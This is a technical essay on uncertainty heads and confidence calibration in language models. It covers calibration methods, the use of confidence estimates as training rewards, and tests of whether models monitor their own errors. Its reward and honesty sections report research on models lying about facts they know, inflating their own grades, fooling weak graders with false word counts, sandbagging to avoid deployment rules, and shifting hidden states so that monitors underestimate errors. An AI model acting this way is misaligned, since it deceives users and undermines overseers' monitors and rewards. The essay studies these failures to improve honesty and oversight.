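There is a good case that pretraining already supplies the information about uncertainty, and a developer only has to teach the model to express it. RLCR started from an ordinary base model and reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.03. Guo and colleagues examined their model's hidden states and concluded that training had sharpened a confidence signal that was already present. GrACE gets its targets from a probe fitted to a finished model. The link between the confidence signal and what the model says also seems to survive post-training. Miao and Ungar took the direction for stated confidence from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and used it to steer the post-trained version, lowering its average stated confidence from 88.4% to 38.6%.

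The best argument for the pretraining head is that a model can't express information it doesn't have. RLCR's AUROC is only 0.69, even on the kind of question it trained on. In Gemma 3 27B, even the hidden states barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Reinforcement learning could create the missing information because it updates the backbone, but RLCR had only 20,000 training questions, all of one kind. Pretraining could give a head labels on a vast range of text, which might help most on unfamiliar questions, where the methods applied after pretraining are weakest.

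The case for later training is currently stronger because working systems already use it, while the benefit of the pretraining head is hypothetical. A developer who wants calibrated answers should try RLCR or a similar method first. The pretraining head would be worth adding if, after the same RLCR training, a model pretrained with it had a clearly higher AUROC on unfamiliar questions than an ordinary base model.

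### When the model is certain and still says something false

Even if a model's wording perfectly reflected its estimated uncertainty, the model could still be dishonest. Suppose it is 99% sure that the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou, but something in its prompt or training leads it to answer Bobo-Dioulasso. A head that estimates whether the model knows the answer should output almost no uncertainty. Hedging the false answer would wrongly suggest that the model didn't know the right one.

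*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement the model believes is false, whether or not it intends to deceive. In one of the paper's five test settings, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered multiple-choice questions correctly when the wording was neutral but incorrectly when the wording implied that the user wanted to cause harm. In another, the researchers trained a model to follow encrypted instructions and deny knowing about them. The model could follow new instructions written in the same code, so an inability to read the code doesn't explain its denials.

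Wang and colleagues tested remedies without using any labels from these settings, because honesty matters most where people can't check the answers. Training on honest responses to unrelated prompts that encouraged deception raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. Neither remedy taught the models the missing facts, so the models must have become more likely to state facts they had already learned. An uncertainty head instead learns which answers are likely to be wrong. OpenAI's confessions, in which a model reports its own misbehaviour, are closer to the honesty problem.

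A head that judges the finished answer might still catch some lies, because a lie is also an error, but Wang and colleagues' results give little reason to rely on this. Asking a model whether its own statement was true detected lies with an average AUROC of 0.82, and asking a version trained for honesty raised this to 0.88. Probes trained to distinguish true statements from false ones did worse than these simpler methods. An uncertainty head trained only on honest mistakes could have the same problem, since the hidden states behind a deliberate falsehood may be quite different.

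## Using the estimate as a reward in later training

A developer could use the uncertainty head's estimates as a reward in reinforcement learning to improve the model's answers. If the head gives one answer a 70% chance of error and another a 10% chance, the second would receive a higher reward. The advantage of this method is that the head can score any answer without a reference answer or a human grader.

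The head's loss compares its estimate with whether the answer was wrong, so the head can only reduce its loss by estimating more accurately. If the model is then rewarded for a low estimate, it gains whenever the estimate falls, even if the answer is no more likely to be right.

### Ways to lower the estimate

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 geography questions correctly, and its head estimates a 40% chance of error for every answer. If the reward is one minus the head's estimate, the average reward is 0.60. The table shows three changes that would raise this average to 0.80.

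| Change in the model | Questions answered correctly | False answers | Head's average estimate of error | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 40% | 0.60 |
| It learns 20 more capitals | 80 | 20 | 20% | 0.80 |
| It replaces 20 wrong answers with vague ones, such as "a city in West Africa" | 60 | 20 | 20% | 0.80 |
| Its hidden states shift so that the head gives lower estimates | 60 | 40 | 20% | 0.80 |

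The model gets the same reward for all three changes, but only the new capitals help the user. The shift in hidden states makes the head's predictions worse, raising its Brier score from 0.24 to 0.28. RLCR doesn't reward such a shift, because it compares the model's stated confidence with whether the answer was right.

The same problem arises when developers reward a model's own certainty without using a head to estimate it. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares several such rewards, including low entropy and agreement with the majority of the model's sampled answers, and shows that all of them strengthen the preferences the model already has. If a model correctly names Ouagadougou as the capital of Burkina Faso in 60% of its attempts and names Bobo-Dioulasso in the other 40%, rewarding the majority answer pushes its accuracy from 60%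 towards 100%. If the percentages are reversed, the same reward pushes its accuracy from 40% towards zero.

In these experiments, performance rose and then fell with every method. The timing of the collapse depended on the model's initial tendencies, such as how well its confidence matched its correctness, and not on engineering choices. Training on small datasets avoided collapse. This fits *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), which found that above a threshold number of problems, the self-assessed reward rose to its maximum while accuracy fell to chance, because the model converged on the same answer to every problem. Models that started out confident enough never collapsed.

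An uncertainty head trained on graded answers should provide a better reward than raw certainty, since it might rate Bobo-Dioulasso as doubtful even when the model repeats that answer. But wherever the head is wrong, using its estimates as a reward would strengthen the model's mistakes, just as rewarding raw certainty would.

### When admitting doubt pays

A developer can also reward the model directly for admitting doubt. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and "I'm uncertain" earns a fixed reward r. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p on average, so the model should answer only when p is above the break-even accuracy, r.

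Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right on each of 50 questions and a 30% chance on each of another 50. The table gives its expected total reward.

| Reward for admitting doubt | Answer everything | Answer only the easier half | Admit doubt everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 45 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 75 | 80 |

If the reward for abstaining is 0.8, the best policy is to abstain on every question, even for a model that knows exactly which questions are easier. A model that can't tell the easier half from the harder half has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, so it should abstain on all of them once the reward for abstaining exceeds 0.5.

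Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, found that a fixed reward for admitting doubt could lead a model to respond "uncertain" always or almost never. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models with rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Llama-3.1-8B initially got 19% of the maths test problems right, averaged over five datasets, and its share of "uncertain" responses rose to 100% during training when the reward was 0.5 or 0.8. Qwen3-8B initially got 75% right, and its share of "uncertain" responses stayed near zero.

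The break-even point explains Llama's collapse better than Qwen's overconfidence. With a reward of 0.8, Qwen should still have answered "uncertain" on the problems it usually failed. It may have given that answer too rarely to learn that it is rewarded, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model produces.

Zeng and colleagues blame a bias in the training algorithm, which samples eight responses to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose an "uncertain" response earns 0.5, and the model gives six right answers, one wrong answer and one "uncertain". The average reward is 0.81, so training discourages the "uncertain" response. With one right answer and six wrong ones, the average is 0.19, so training encourages it. But an "uncertain" response earns more than the group's average exactly when its reward is higher than the accuracy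 of the other responses, so the algorithm is mostly just applying the break-even between answering and expressing doubt.

Their remedy, UCPO, compares right and wrong answers only with one another. "Uncertain" responses get the training signal of a right answer multiplied by

γ = [w/(u + w)]·(1 − u) − [r/(r + w)]·u

where r, w and u are now the shares of right, wrong and uncertain responses to the question. With two right answers, four wrong and two uncertain, γ is 0.42, so training encourages doubt. With two right, one wrong and five uncertain, γ is −0.35, so training discourages it. When Zeng and colleagues removed this adjustment, Llama declined to answer about 80% of test questions.

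The table shows Llama's results on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. The percentages are calculated from the precision and F1 scores that Zeng and colleagues published.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 54.2% | 0% |
| Fixed reward of 0.2 | 28.5% | 41.0% | 30.5% |
| Fixed reward of 0.5 | 16.4% | 12.1% | 71.5% |
| Fixed reward of 0.8 | 7.1% | 5.5% | 87.4% |
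| UCPO | 45.3% | 29.0% | 25.7% |

UCPO nearly halved the number of wrong answers and lost hardly any right ones. On GPQA-Diamond, a hard science test with four options per question, right answers fell from 22.6% to 11.3%, but the original model did no better than guessing. UCPO's threshold for answering "uncertain" moves with the mix of responses during training, so a user can't take that answer to mean that the chance of error is above some fixed level.

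### When a model grades itself

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested what happens when a model's assessment of its own work determines its reward. Their study, from the UK AI Security Institute, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B under three conditions:

- In the control condition, the model did the task and earned a reward based on an outside measure of quality.
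- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade didn't affect the reward.
- In the self-grading condition, the model's grade was its reward.

In the self-grading condition, a model that always gives itself full marks gets the maximum reward whatever it writes, so no honest policy can do better. When Llama summarised news articles, its reward rose to about 0.95, but its score for overlap with reference summaries stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for the control model.

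The average gap between grade and actual quality was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when it wasn't. Separating the grade from the reward removed much of the inflation but left the model heavily overconfident, which isn't surprising, since nothing then rewarded accurate grades. The gap was smaller on film reviews, where the model only had to decide whether each one was positive. There it was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward. Mistral inflated its grades on simple arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right.

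These were short runs on 100 examples per task. Africa and Ting also warn that a more capable model could inflate its grades even if they don't affect its reward, for instance to influence whether its developers deploy it.

A reward from an uncertainty head is harder to inflate than one from a written grade, because the model has to change its answer or its hidden states rather than just write a better number.

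### Using internal features as rewards

A developer can prevent the model from gaining through changes in its hidden states by having the head read a frozen copy of the model. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this with probes on Gemma-3-12B-IT, a post-trained Google model. To train the probes, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro check claims in the model's answers using web search. The method then worked as follows:

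1. One probe finds factual claims in the model's text, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
2. For each suspicious claim, the model decides in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a suitable response.
3. Another probe estimates whether the retraction or correction resolves the problem, using the hidden states of the frozen copy.
4. The program multiplies this estimate by scores for legibility and relevance, and the product is the reward.

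The main result is a 58% reduction in false claims, but most of this depends on running the probes alongside the model and choosing the best of 32 proposed repairs. Of every 100 false claims the original model would have made, training alone prevented 10. Inserting repairs into the text prevented another 35, because the model no longer built on its mistakes and may have become more careful. The repairs themselves resolved 13 more.

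Part of the benefit also came without reinforcement learning. According to Goodfire's summary of *Features as Rewards*, inserting repairs written by the original model prevented about 25 of the 100 false claims. The 10% reduction from training is still interesting because the model was rewarded for repairing claims, not for avoiding false ones.

The model doesn't seem to have achieved that 10% by avoiding difficult claims. Its ordinary answers averaged 63.4 factual claims, compared with 63.6 before training, and Gemini chose them over the original model's answers 50.9% of the time. The estimates remained useful when the probes read the trained model instead of the frozen copy. However, Gemini both labelled the training data and judged the final results, so training could have taught the model to repeat Gemini's mistakes. Prasad and colleagues checked some of the labels by hand to guard against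 this.

The main advantage is lower cost. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 using Gemini with web search.

An accurate uncertainty head may still not be useful as a reward. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which used a probe on a frozen model to reward another model for writing suitable training tasks, warns that a probe gives almost no training signal if it scores all the sampled outputs alike. For example, an uncertainty head might separate easy questions from hard ones very well but give ten answers to the same question estimates between 31% and 33%, so reinforcement learning would have little basis for favoring one answer over another.

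### Whether the monitor stays accurate

Training a model against an internal monitor can make the monitor less reliable. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) measured this effect in probes that detect toxic text in Gemma-3-1B.

In preference training, a probe compared five responses to each prompt, and the model learned to prefer the least toxic one. The probe influenced training only through this choice of text. In fine-tuning, the model trained on toxic comments with a penalty proportional to the probe's estimate. The penalty's gradient passed through the frozen probe into the backbone, so training could lower the estimate by changing the hidden states directly.

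The table gives the share of toxic responses and the AUROC of three kinds of probe. The held-out probes were not used to train the model, and Wehner and Fritz fitted the new probes to the finished model. About 22% to 23% of the original model's responses were toxic.

| Training | Toxic responses | Probe used in training | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences from a text classifier | 11% | none | 0.866 | 0.770 |
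| Preferences from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning without a penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |

Probe-based preference training reduced toxicity and left the probes accurate. The fine-tuning penalty had little effect on toxicity. It slightly lowered the AUROC of the probe it used, but a new probe could still detect toxic responses. Each result comes from one run and 100 test prompts, so the difference between 38% and 35% is only three responses.

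A high AUROC also doesn't show that a monitor is still calibrated. Wehner and Fritz suspect that the penalty lowered the probe's estimates for both toxic and harmless responses without changing how the responses ranked. In the geography example, the same shift would make a user believe that a model with a 40% error rate was wrong only 20% of the time.

In one study of image generators, however, using the model's own judgment as the reward made that judgment worse. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, studied models that can both draw a picture and judge whether it matches a description. They blocked the reward's gradient from passing through the judge, but the judge and the generator shared weights, so training the generator still changed the judge. Its AUROC on a fixed set of good and bad images fell from 0.812 to 0.630.

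A frozen copy of the judge kept its AUROC on that set but became unreliable on new images. As the generator changed, the correlation between the frozen judge's scores and those of outside evaluators fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Performance on GenEval, which tests whether images match their descriptions, fell by 7.6 points with the frozen judge and 9.4 with the shared one.

Freezing worked for Prasad and colleagues but not for Chen and Pan. The systems differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that Prasad and colleagues fitted their probes to labels from outside the model, while Chen and Pan's judge was the model's own tendency to answer "yes". Prasad and colleagues also trained their language model for only 360 steps, and they acknowledge that their result might not hold with more training.

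### Giving the report its own reward

Rewarding accurate confidence removes the incentive to lower the estimate, but it doesn't always make the estimate better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a calibration reward that reduced calibration error without improving AUROC. The models started with a few high confidence values and rarely produced others, so training mostly changed how often they used each one.

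The reward can also reinforce a model's misuse of the confidence scale. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a small Qwen model's average reported confidence stayed near 10% for hundreds of training steps while its accuracy improved. Its written analysis often expressed high confidence, so it was probably rating its confidence from 0 to 10 instead of from 0 to 100.

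*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) finds that the gradients for accuracy and calibration can conflict when one reward combines them, and proposes training the two separately. OpenAI uses a similar separation for confessions, which cover misbehaviour as well as uncertainty.

After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a report, called a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and describes any uncertainties or difficult judgments. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so admitting to cheating doesn't lower the answer's reward.

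Suppose a model has earned 1 point by cheating on a programming test. If it denies cheating, it will fool the grader of its confession half the time and earn 0.5 points on average, while an honest admission will earn it 0.9. With separate rewards, the model gets a total of 1.9 points for admitting the cheating and 1.5 for denying it. If it also lost its original point by admitting the cheating, it would get only 0.9, and denial would be the better policy.

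*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty should usually be the easiest way to earn the confession reward. A model that cheated can point to what it did, and a grader can check one admitted fault more easily than search a whole answer for hidden ones. The grader therefore doesn't need to know in advance whether the model misbehaved, and a developer could add confessions to ordinary training tasks.

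OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This seems to be a share of all cases, so the share of violations it failed to confess to would be higher. If the model misbehaved in half the cases, for example, that share would be 8.8%.

In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The task was to write sentences of specified lengths, and the model learned to fool the grader by labelling sentences with false word counts. The grader became less accurate at judging the answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly all of the model's failures.

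However, confessions are least reliable for the errors that an uncertainty head is meant to catch. Most of the missed violations occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't detect its own mistake. For example, a model that has learned that the capital of Burkina Faso is Bobo-Dioulasso wouldn't report that answer as an error. If the grader rewards plausible doubts that it can't check, the model could also learn to list doubts that don't reflect its actual uncertainty.

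Confessions also reveal misbehaviour but don't prevent it, and OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept. In a later comparison by Barak and colleagues, training made confessions more explicit on most tests but apparently less explicit on a test of deliberate underperformance (sandbagging). In that test, the model often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers, but not that it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models.

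### Freezing, refitting or checking only

If a developer uses the head from pretraining as a reward in reinforcement learning, they have to freeze both the head and a copy of the backbone, and run that copy on every answer. Freezing only the head isn't enough because reinforcement learning changes the hidden states it reads. The frozen copy stops the model from raising its reward by shifting its hidden states, but the model can still raise it by writing vaguer answers or answers that the head misjudges.

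Refitting the head on fresh answers helps it stay accurate as the model changes, provided the labels come from an outside source. Chen and Pan tried updating their frozen judge with its own labels after every 2,000 training steps. Each update improved its agreement with outside evaluators for a while, but peak agreement fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds. Using outside evaluators for about one in sixteen images worked much better. The GenEval score rose from 0.495 before training to 0.602 with their full method, but fell to 0.449 without outside evaluators. A language-model developer could similarly have people or a search-based grader check a sample of answers, then use the results to correct the rewards and refit the head.

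The safest choice is to keep the head out of the reward and use it only for checking. The developer can still train the model's stated confidence against graded answers, as in RLCR, and keep training the head on the same grades behind a stop-gradient. The head may still need refitting as the backbone changes, but lowering the head's estimates no longer increases the model's reward. The developer gives up an easy-to-compute reward for text that is hard to grade, which seems reasonable while the head's reliability is unproven.

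## Testing whether the head monitors the model

An uncertainty head can predict errors well without using any information about the model it belongs to. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions about capitals correctly and 30% of questions about small rivers. A head that estimates a 10% chance of error for every capital and 70% for every river is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC is 0.81 if the test has equal numbers of both. But anyone could get the same two numbers from the model's past results by topic. If a user asks about ten rivers, the head gives every answer the same estimate, so it can't help the user find the three that are right.

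A head like this wouldn't show that joint training had taught the model anything about itself, which is the proposed benefit. Five checks can distinguish self-monitoring from recognising hard questions, and each rules out an explanation that the earlier ones don't.

### What the question alone reveals

The simplest check is to train a second predictor that receives only the question. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, divide the information in a hidden state into a question side, which any model could share, and a model side, such as whether this model has stored the answer. They describe three shortcuts on the question side:

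- Topic: if a model is strong in science and weak in history, a head can succeed by detecting history.
- Format: a model that guesses gets yes-or-no questions right half the time and open questions almost never.
- Faulty answer keys: one key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so the grader counts his other fields as errors, and a head can learn which kinds of question have incomplete keys.

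The SelfAware dataset is meant to test self-knowledge by asking models to recognise unanswerable questions such as "What is a happy life?". Seo and colleagues point out that the correct response is the same for every model, whatever it knows, so the dataset tests reading comprehension instead.

To correct for this, they subtract the question-only score from the head's score. If the head has an AUROC of 0.85 and the question-only predictor 0.78, the model side contributes about 0.07. This estimate is approximate because the two sides overlap. A model often lacks a fact because the fact is obscure, and the subtraction attributes everything that obscurity predicts to the question, even if the head detected the missing fact. A weak question-only predictor can cause the opposite error, because it misses some of what the question reveals and the subtraction counts the remainder as self-knowledge.

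### Swapping the model

A second language model makes a much stronger question-only predictor. The experimenter gives both models the same questions and trains a probe on each model's hidden states to predict the first model's errors. The second model can recognise hard questions just as well but has no access to the first model's state. If its probe predicts those errors equally well, the first model's probe gives no evidence of self-monitoring.

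Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, made this comparison by fine-tuning whole models. They trained Llama3-70B to predict which exam questions it would answer correctly, and Qwen2.5-72B to predict the same thing about Llama. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have scored about the same as either model. The comparison was therefore unlikely to detect self-knowledge even if Llama had some.

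When Xiao and colleagues also showed the predictors Llama's answer, Qwen predicted whether it was correct more accurately than Llama did, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly. They also trained a small model on the records of eight models at once. Its AUROC was on average 0.041 higher than that of predictors trained on one model's record, though each of those had only an eighth as many examples. Much of what predicts one model's errors evidently predicts other models' errors too.

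That overlap can also hide self-knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. If a second model remembers a fact, the first probably does too, so a probe can use the second model's memory as a stand-in for the first's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore also scored their probes, which were trained on all the questions, on only those where one model was right and the other wrong.

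The table gives the AUROC of a probe on the model's own hidden states minus the AUROC of the best probe on another model's hidden states. The probes use the hidden states at the last token of the question, before any answer tokens, and the figures are averages over layers. TriviaQA and HotpotQA test factual recall, and MATH contains competition math problems.

| Model | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, models disagree | HotpotQA, all questions | HotpotQA, models disagree | MATH, models disagree |
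|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

On the full question sets, only Gemma's own states predicted its errors better than other models' states did. Gemma's states were also unusually good at predicting other models' errors, so they may represent questions better. On questions where the models disagreed, every model's own states had an advantage for facts, but no model's did for maths. All eight factual differences were statistically significant. The factual advantage was absent in early layers and became reliable between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network, which fits a process of looking up a stored fact. The difficulty of a maths problem seems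 to depend more on the problem itself, which is available to any model.

This is the best evidence that hidden states contain private information about errors, but the effect is small. The published percentages imply that the own-state probes had an AUROC of only about 0.5 to 0.6 on TriviaQA questions where the models disagreed. The method may also exaggerate the advantage of these probes. On those questions, the first model is right exactly when the second is wrong, so signs that the second model remembers the answer mislead its probe about whether the first model is right. The gap therefore reflects this disadvantage as well as any private information in the first model's states.

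Stated confidence appears to contain even less private information. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models to say yes or no to whether they could solve questions from six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models ranked difficulty in nearly the same way and differed mostly in how readily they said yes. When two models disagreed about whether they could solve a question, saying yes only very weakly predicted which one did better, and this relationship disappeared after accounting for some models being better overall. Maths appeared to be an exception because reasoning models solved the problems before stating their confidence. These results are compatible with those of Ashuach and colleagues if a weak private signal exists in the hidden states but doesn't affect the model's stated confidence.

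There is also some evidence that models have privileged access to things other than correctness. Ashuach and colleagues describe work by Binder and colleagues in which models trained on their own behaviour predicted their own hypothetical choices better than other models could, though mostly in simple settings. They also cite work by Li and colleagues in which models explained their own internal computations better than outside models did. However, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect a model's answer. Each model was trained on claims about itself and about the other, and the two were equally good at predicting either one.

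### New subjects and new tasks

A head that monitors the model should work even on subjects it never trained on, because the model's state is available for any question. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) combined a test of this with the swapped-model control. They trained three vision-language models to predict the percentage of correct answers on a kind of task, such as counting objects or reading charts. One version of each model learned from its own past accuracy, and another from a different model's. They then tested both versions on kinds of task left out of training.

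The table gives the average overestimate of accuracy in percentage points, then how often the model correctly predicted which of two new kinds of task it would do better on. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | Overestimate: untrained | Own record | Other model's record | Correct choices: untrained | Own record | Other model's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +15.6 | +2.3 | −7.5 | 48% | 53% | 61% |
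| Gemma-4-31B | +12.8 | −0.9 | −9.1 | 57% | 48% | 63% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | +14.8 | +0.2 | +7.6 | 50% | 68% | 52% |

Training each model on its own record taught it how accurate it was overall, which removed nearly all of the overconfidence. It didn't reliably teach the models which tasks were hard for them, and for two of the three, training on another model's record worked better. Using the average accuracy of other models would have given the right choice 94% to 96% of the time. Calibration error can therefore fall a lot even if a model has learned only its overall accuracy.

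However, information about particular weaknesses appeared once the models began to answer. Kim and Moon had 26 open models answer five questions of each kind and averaged the probability each model gave its own answers. They then correlated this average with how much better the model did on a task than other models' results would suggest. The correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.12 for predictions the models made before answering and −0.01 when the probabilities came from another model. A probe on the hidden states before answering also revealed little. These results suggest testing an uncertainty head on the answer's tokens as well as at the end of the question.

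In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer trained ten open models, each with a linear probe, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. On test topics left out of training, the correlation between estimate and accuracy was 0.73. Before training it was 0.04, but that figure is for confidence stated in words, so part of the gain may come from switching to a probe.

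Yax and colleagues then compared the estimates with accuracy and output consistency. They defined accuracy as the probability the model gave to the correct option. Consistency is 1 if the model puts all its probability on one option, right or wrong, and 0 if it spreads its probability evenly. On the arithmetic test, whose problems were very similar to the training problems, the estimates correlated more strongly with accuracy, by 0.27. On medicine and general science, where the test topics were quite different from the training topics, they correlated more strongly with consistency, by 0.12. The estimates also switched to following consistency when Yax and colleagues tested models trained on arithmetic on medicine or science questions. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more the estimate reflected consistency.

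This matters for a head trained during pretraining, because a pretraining corpus covers so many subjects that most test questions will resemble something in it. The head might then predict accuracy well almost everywhere by having learned how the model did on similar questions. Yax and colleagues compare this to an outside observer's knowledge. It would be useful, but it wouldn't be self-monitoring, and a test on ordinary subjects couldn't distinguish the two.

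An estimate that the model can use should also carry over to a different kind of judgment. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, by Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, tested this with two tasks. The model either states its confidence in a single answer or chooses which of two questions it is more likely to answer correctly. The table gives the AUROC of GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence on three benchmarks it hadn't trained on, covering common misconceptions, medicine and law.

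| Test | Before training | Trained to rate single answers | Trained to compare questions | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| LegalBench | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training on single answers raised AUROC by 0.05 on these new subjects, compared with 0.17 on familiar ones, and it increased the calibration error on TruthfulQA from 0.10 to 0.18. Training the model to rate single answers didn't help it compare answers, or vice versa. If both tasks used the same internal estimate and training improved that estimate, training on one task should have helped with the other. But training may have changed only how the model turned an existing estimate into a number or a choice, in which case we can't infer much about the estimate itself from the lack of transfer. Training on both tasks improved GPT-4.1-mini's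 performance on both, but it helped Llama-3.1-70B only with single answers and made its comparisons slightly worse.

A small university project, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Self-Prediction* (York, Sauers and colleagues, 2024), found even less transfer. The team trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on five tasks that rewarded accurate reports about itself, including its confidence and the entropy of its choices. The only clear improvement was on a task in which the model encodes a secret word as numbers and a copy of the model decodes it. That skill carried over to 358 new words, but the model's confidence reports and other self-predictions didn't improve. York and colleagues suspect that the confidence task gave little training signal because the model was already stating extreme values. The project spent only $44.50 on computing, so it is weak evidence that larger-scale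 training would also fail.

### Errors made with high confidence

The result about consistency shows that the swapped-model control is not enough. Consistency is a property of the model's own state, so a head that tracks it could beat a probe on another model. But a developer can already compute consistency from the model's output probabilities, so the head has to outperform both those probabilities and the probe on the other model.

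Accuracy and consistency diverge when a model is confident in a wrong answer. Suppose a question with four options asks for the capital of Burkina Faso, and the model gives Bobo-Dioulasso 97% and the other three cities, including the correct answer, Ouagadougou, 1% each. Its accuracy on the question is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88. If it gave Ouagadougou 97% instead, its accuracy would be 0.97 but its consistency would still be 0.88, so a head that tracks consistency would give the same estimate in both cases.

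Yax and colleagues saw this on medical questions, where Qwen3.5-9B's estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The estimates were often high where accuracy was close to zero. They never fell below 25%, the chance level for four options, although the model did worse than chance on many questions. Moving the probe to the middle of the network preserved the correlation with consistency but removed most of the correlation with accuracy. Yax and colleagues suggest that false beliefs learned from the training text may look the same as true ones in the model's internal activations.

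To test for this, an experimenter can keep only the answers to which the model assigned at least 90% probability and compute the head's AUROC within that group. A head that copies the output probability will score close to 0.5. Eusebi and colleagues' probe passed a similar test within bands of equal probability, so a head may be able to pass this one. These high-confidence errors also matter most to users. Liu and colleagues cite work by Simhi and colleagues showing that errors made with high certainty occur consistently across models and tasks.

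### Changing what the model knows

All of these checks compare questions that differ in many ways at once. The most direct check is to change what the model knows while keeping the questions the same. Anthropic's researchers did something close to this. They found that the value head's estimate rose when they put an article before a question, but this changed the prompt rather than the model's stored knowledge.

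An experimenter could invent several hundred places, measure the head's estimates for questions about them, and divide the places into three groups at random. The model would then train further, with the head frozen, on ordinary text and on sentences about two of the groups. The table gives the chance of error that three kinds of head would estimate, assuming the model starts with no knowledge of the places.

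| Group | Further training | Actual error rate | Head that tracks knowledge | Head that tracks familiar names | Head that tracks hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | 200 sentences that give the answer | 98% → 10% | 98% → 10% | 98% → 10% | stays at 98% |
| Mentioned | 200 sentences that name the place but don't give the answer | stays at 98% | stays at 98% | 98% → 10% | stays at 98% |
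| Untouched | none | stays at 98% | stays at 98% | stays at 98% | stays at 98% |

The group that the text only mentions is needed because a head can easily predict that the model knows a fact when only the name is familiar. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced factual questions to their names and nouns, probes could still predict much of what they had from the full questions. The untouched group shows whether the extra training has changed the hidden states so much that the frozen head can no longer read them.

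The experimenter could also teach the model false answers about a fourth group. A head that tracks the model's beliefs should give low estimates for these, as it does for the true answers, because nothing inside the model marks the false answers as false. A head that passed the other tests but missed these errors would be working as well as it could.

### A head learns to predict its labels

A related argument from alignment research is that a head trained on labels with mistakes may learn to predict the grader instead of the truth. Suppose one head predicts whether an answer is true, and another predicts whether the grader will mark it as true. Both use the same knowledge of the world in the backbone and differ only in what they extract from it. The heads agree wherever the grader is right, so training on those examples can't distinguish them, but the head that predicts the grader has the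 lower loss wherever the grader is wrong.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, and the grader marks 30 of them wrongly because its key contains outdated river lengths. A head that predicts with certainty whether each answer is actually correct has a Brier score of 0.03 against the grader's marks. A head that has learned to predict the marks themselves, including the 30 errors, scores 0. Training therefore favours the second head, even though its predictions about whether those 30 answers are correct are wrong.

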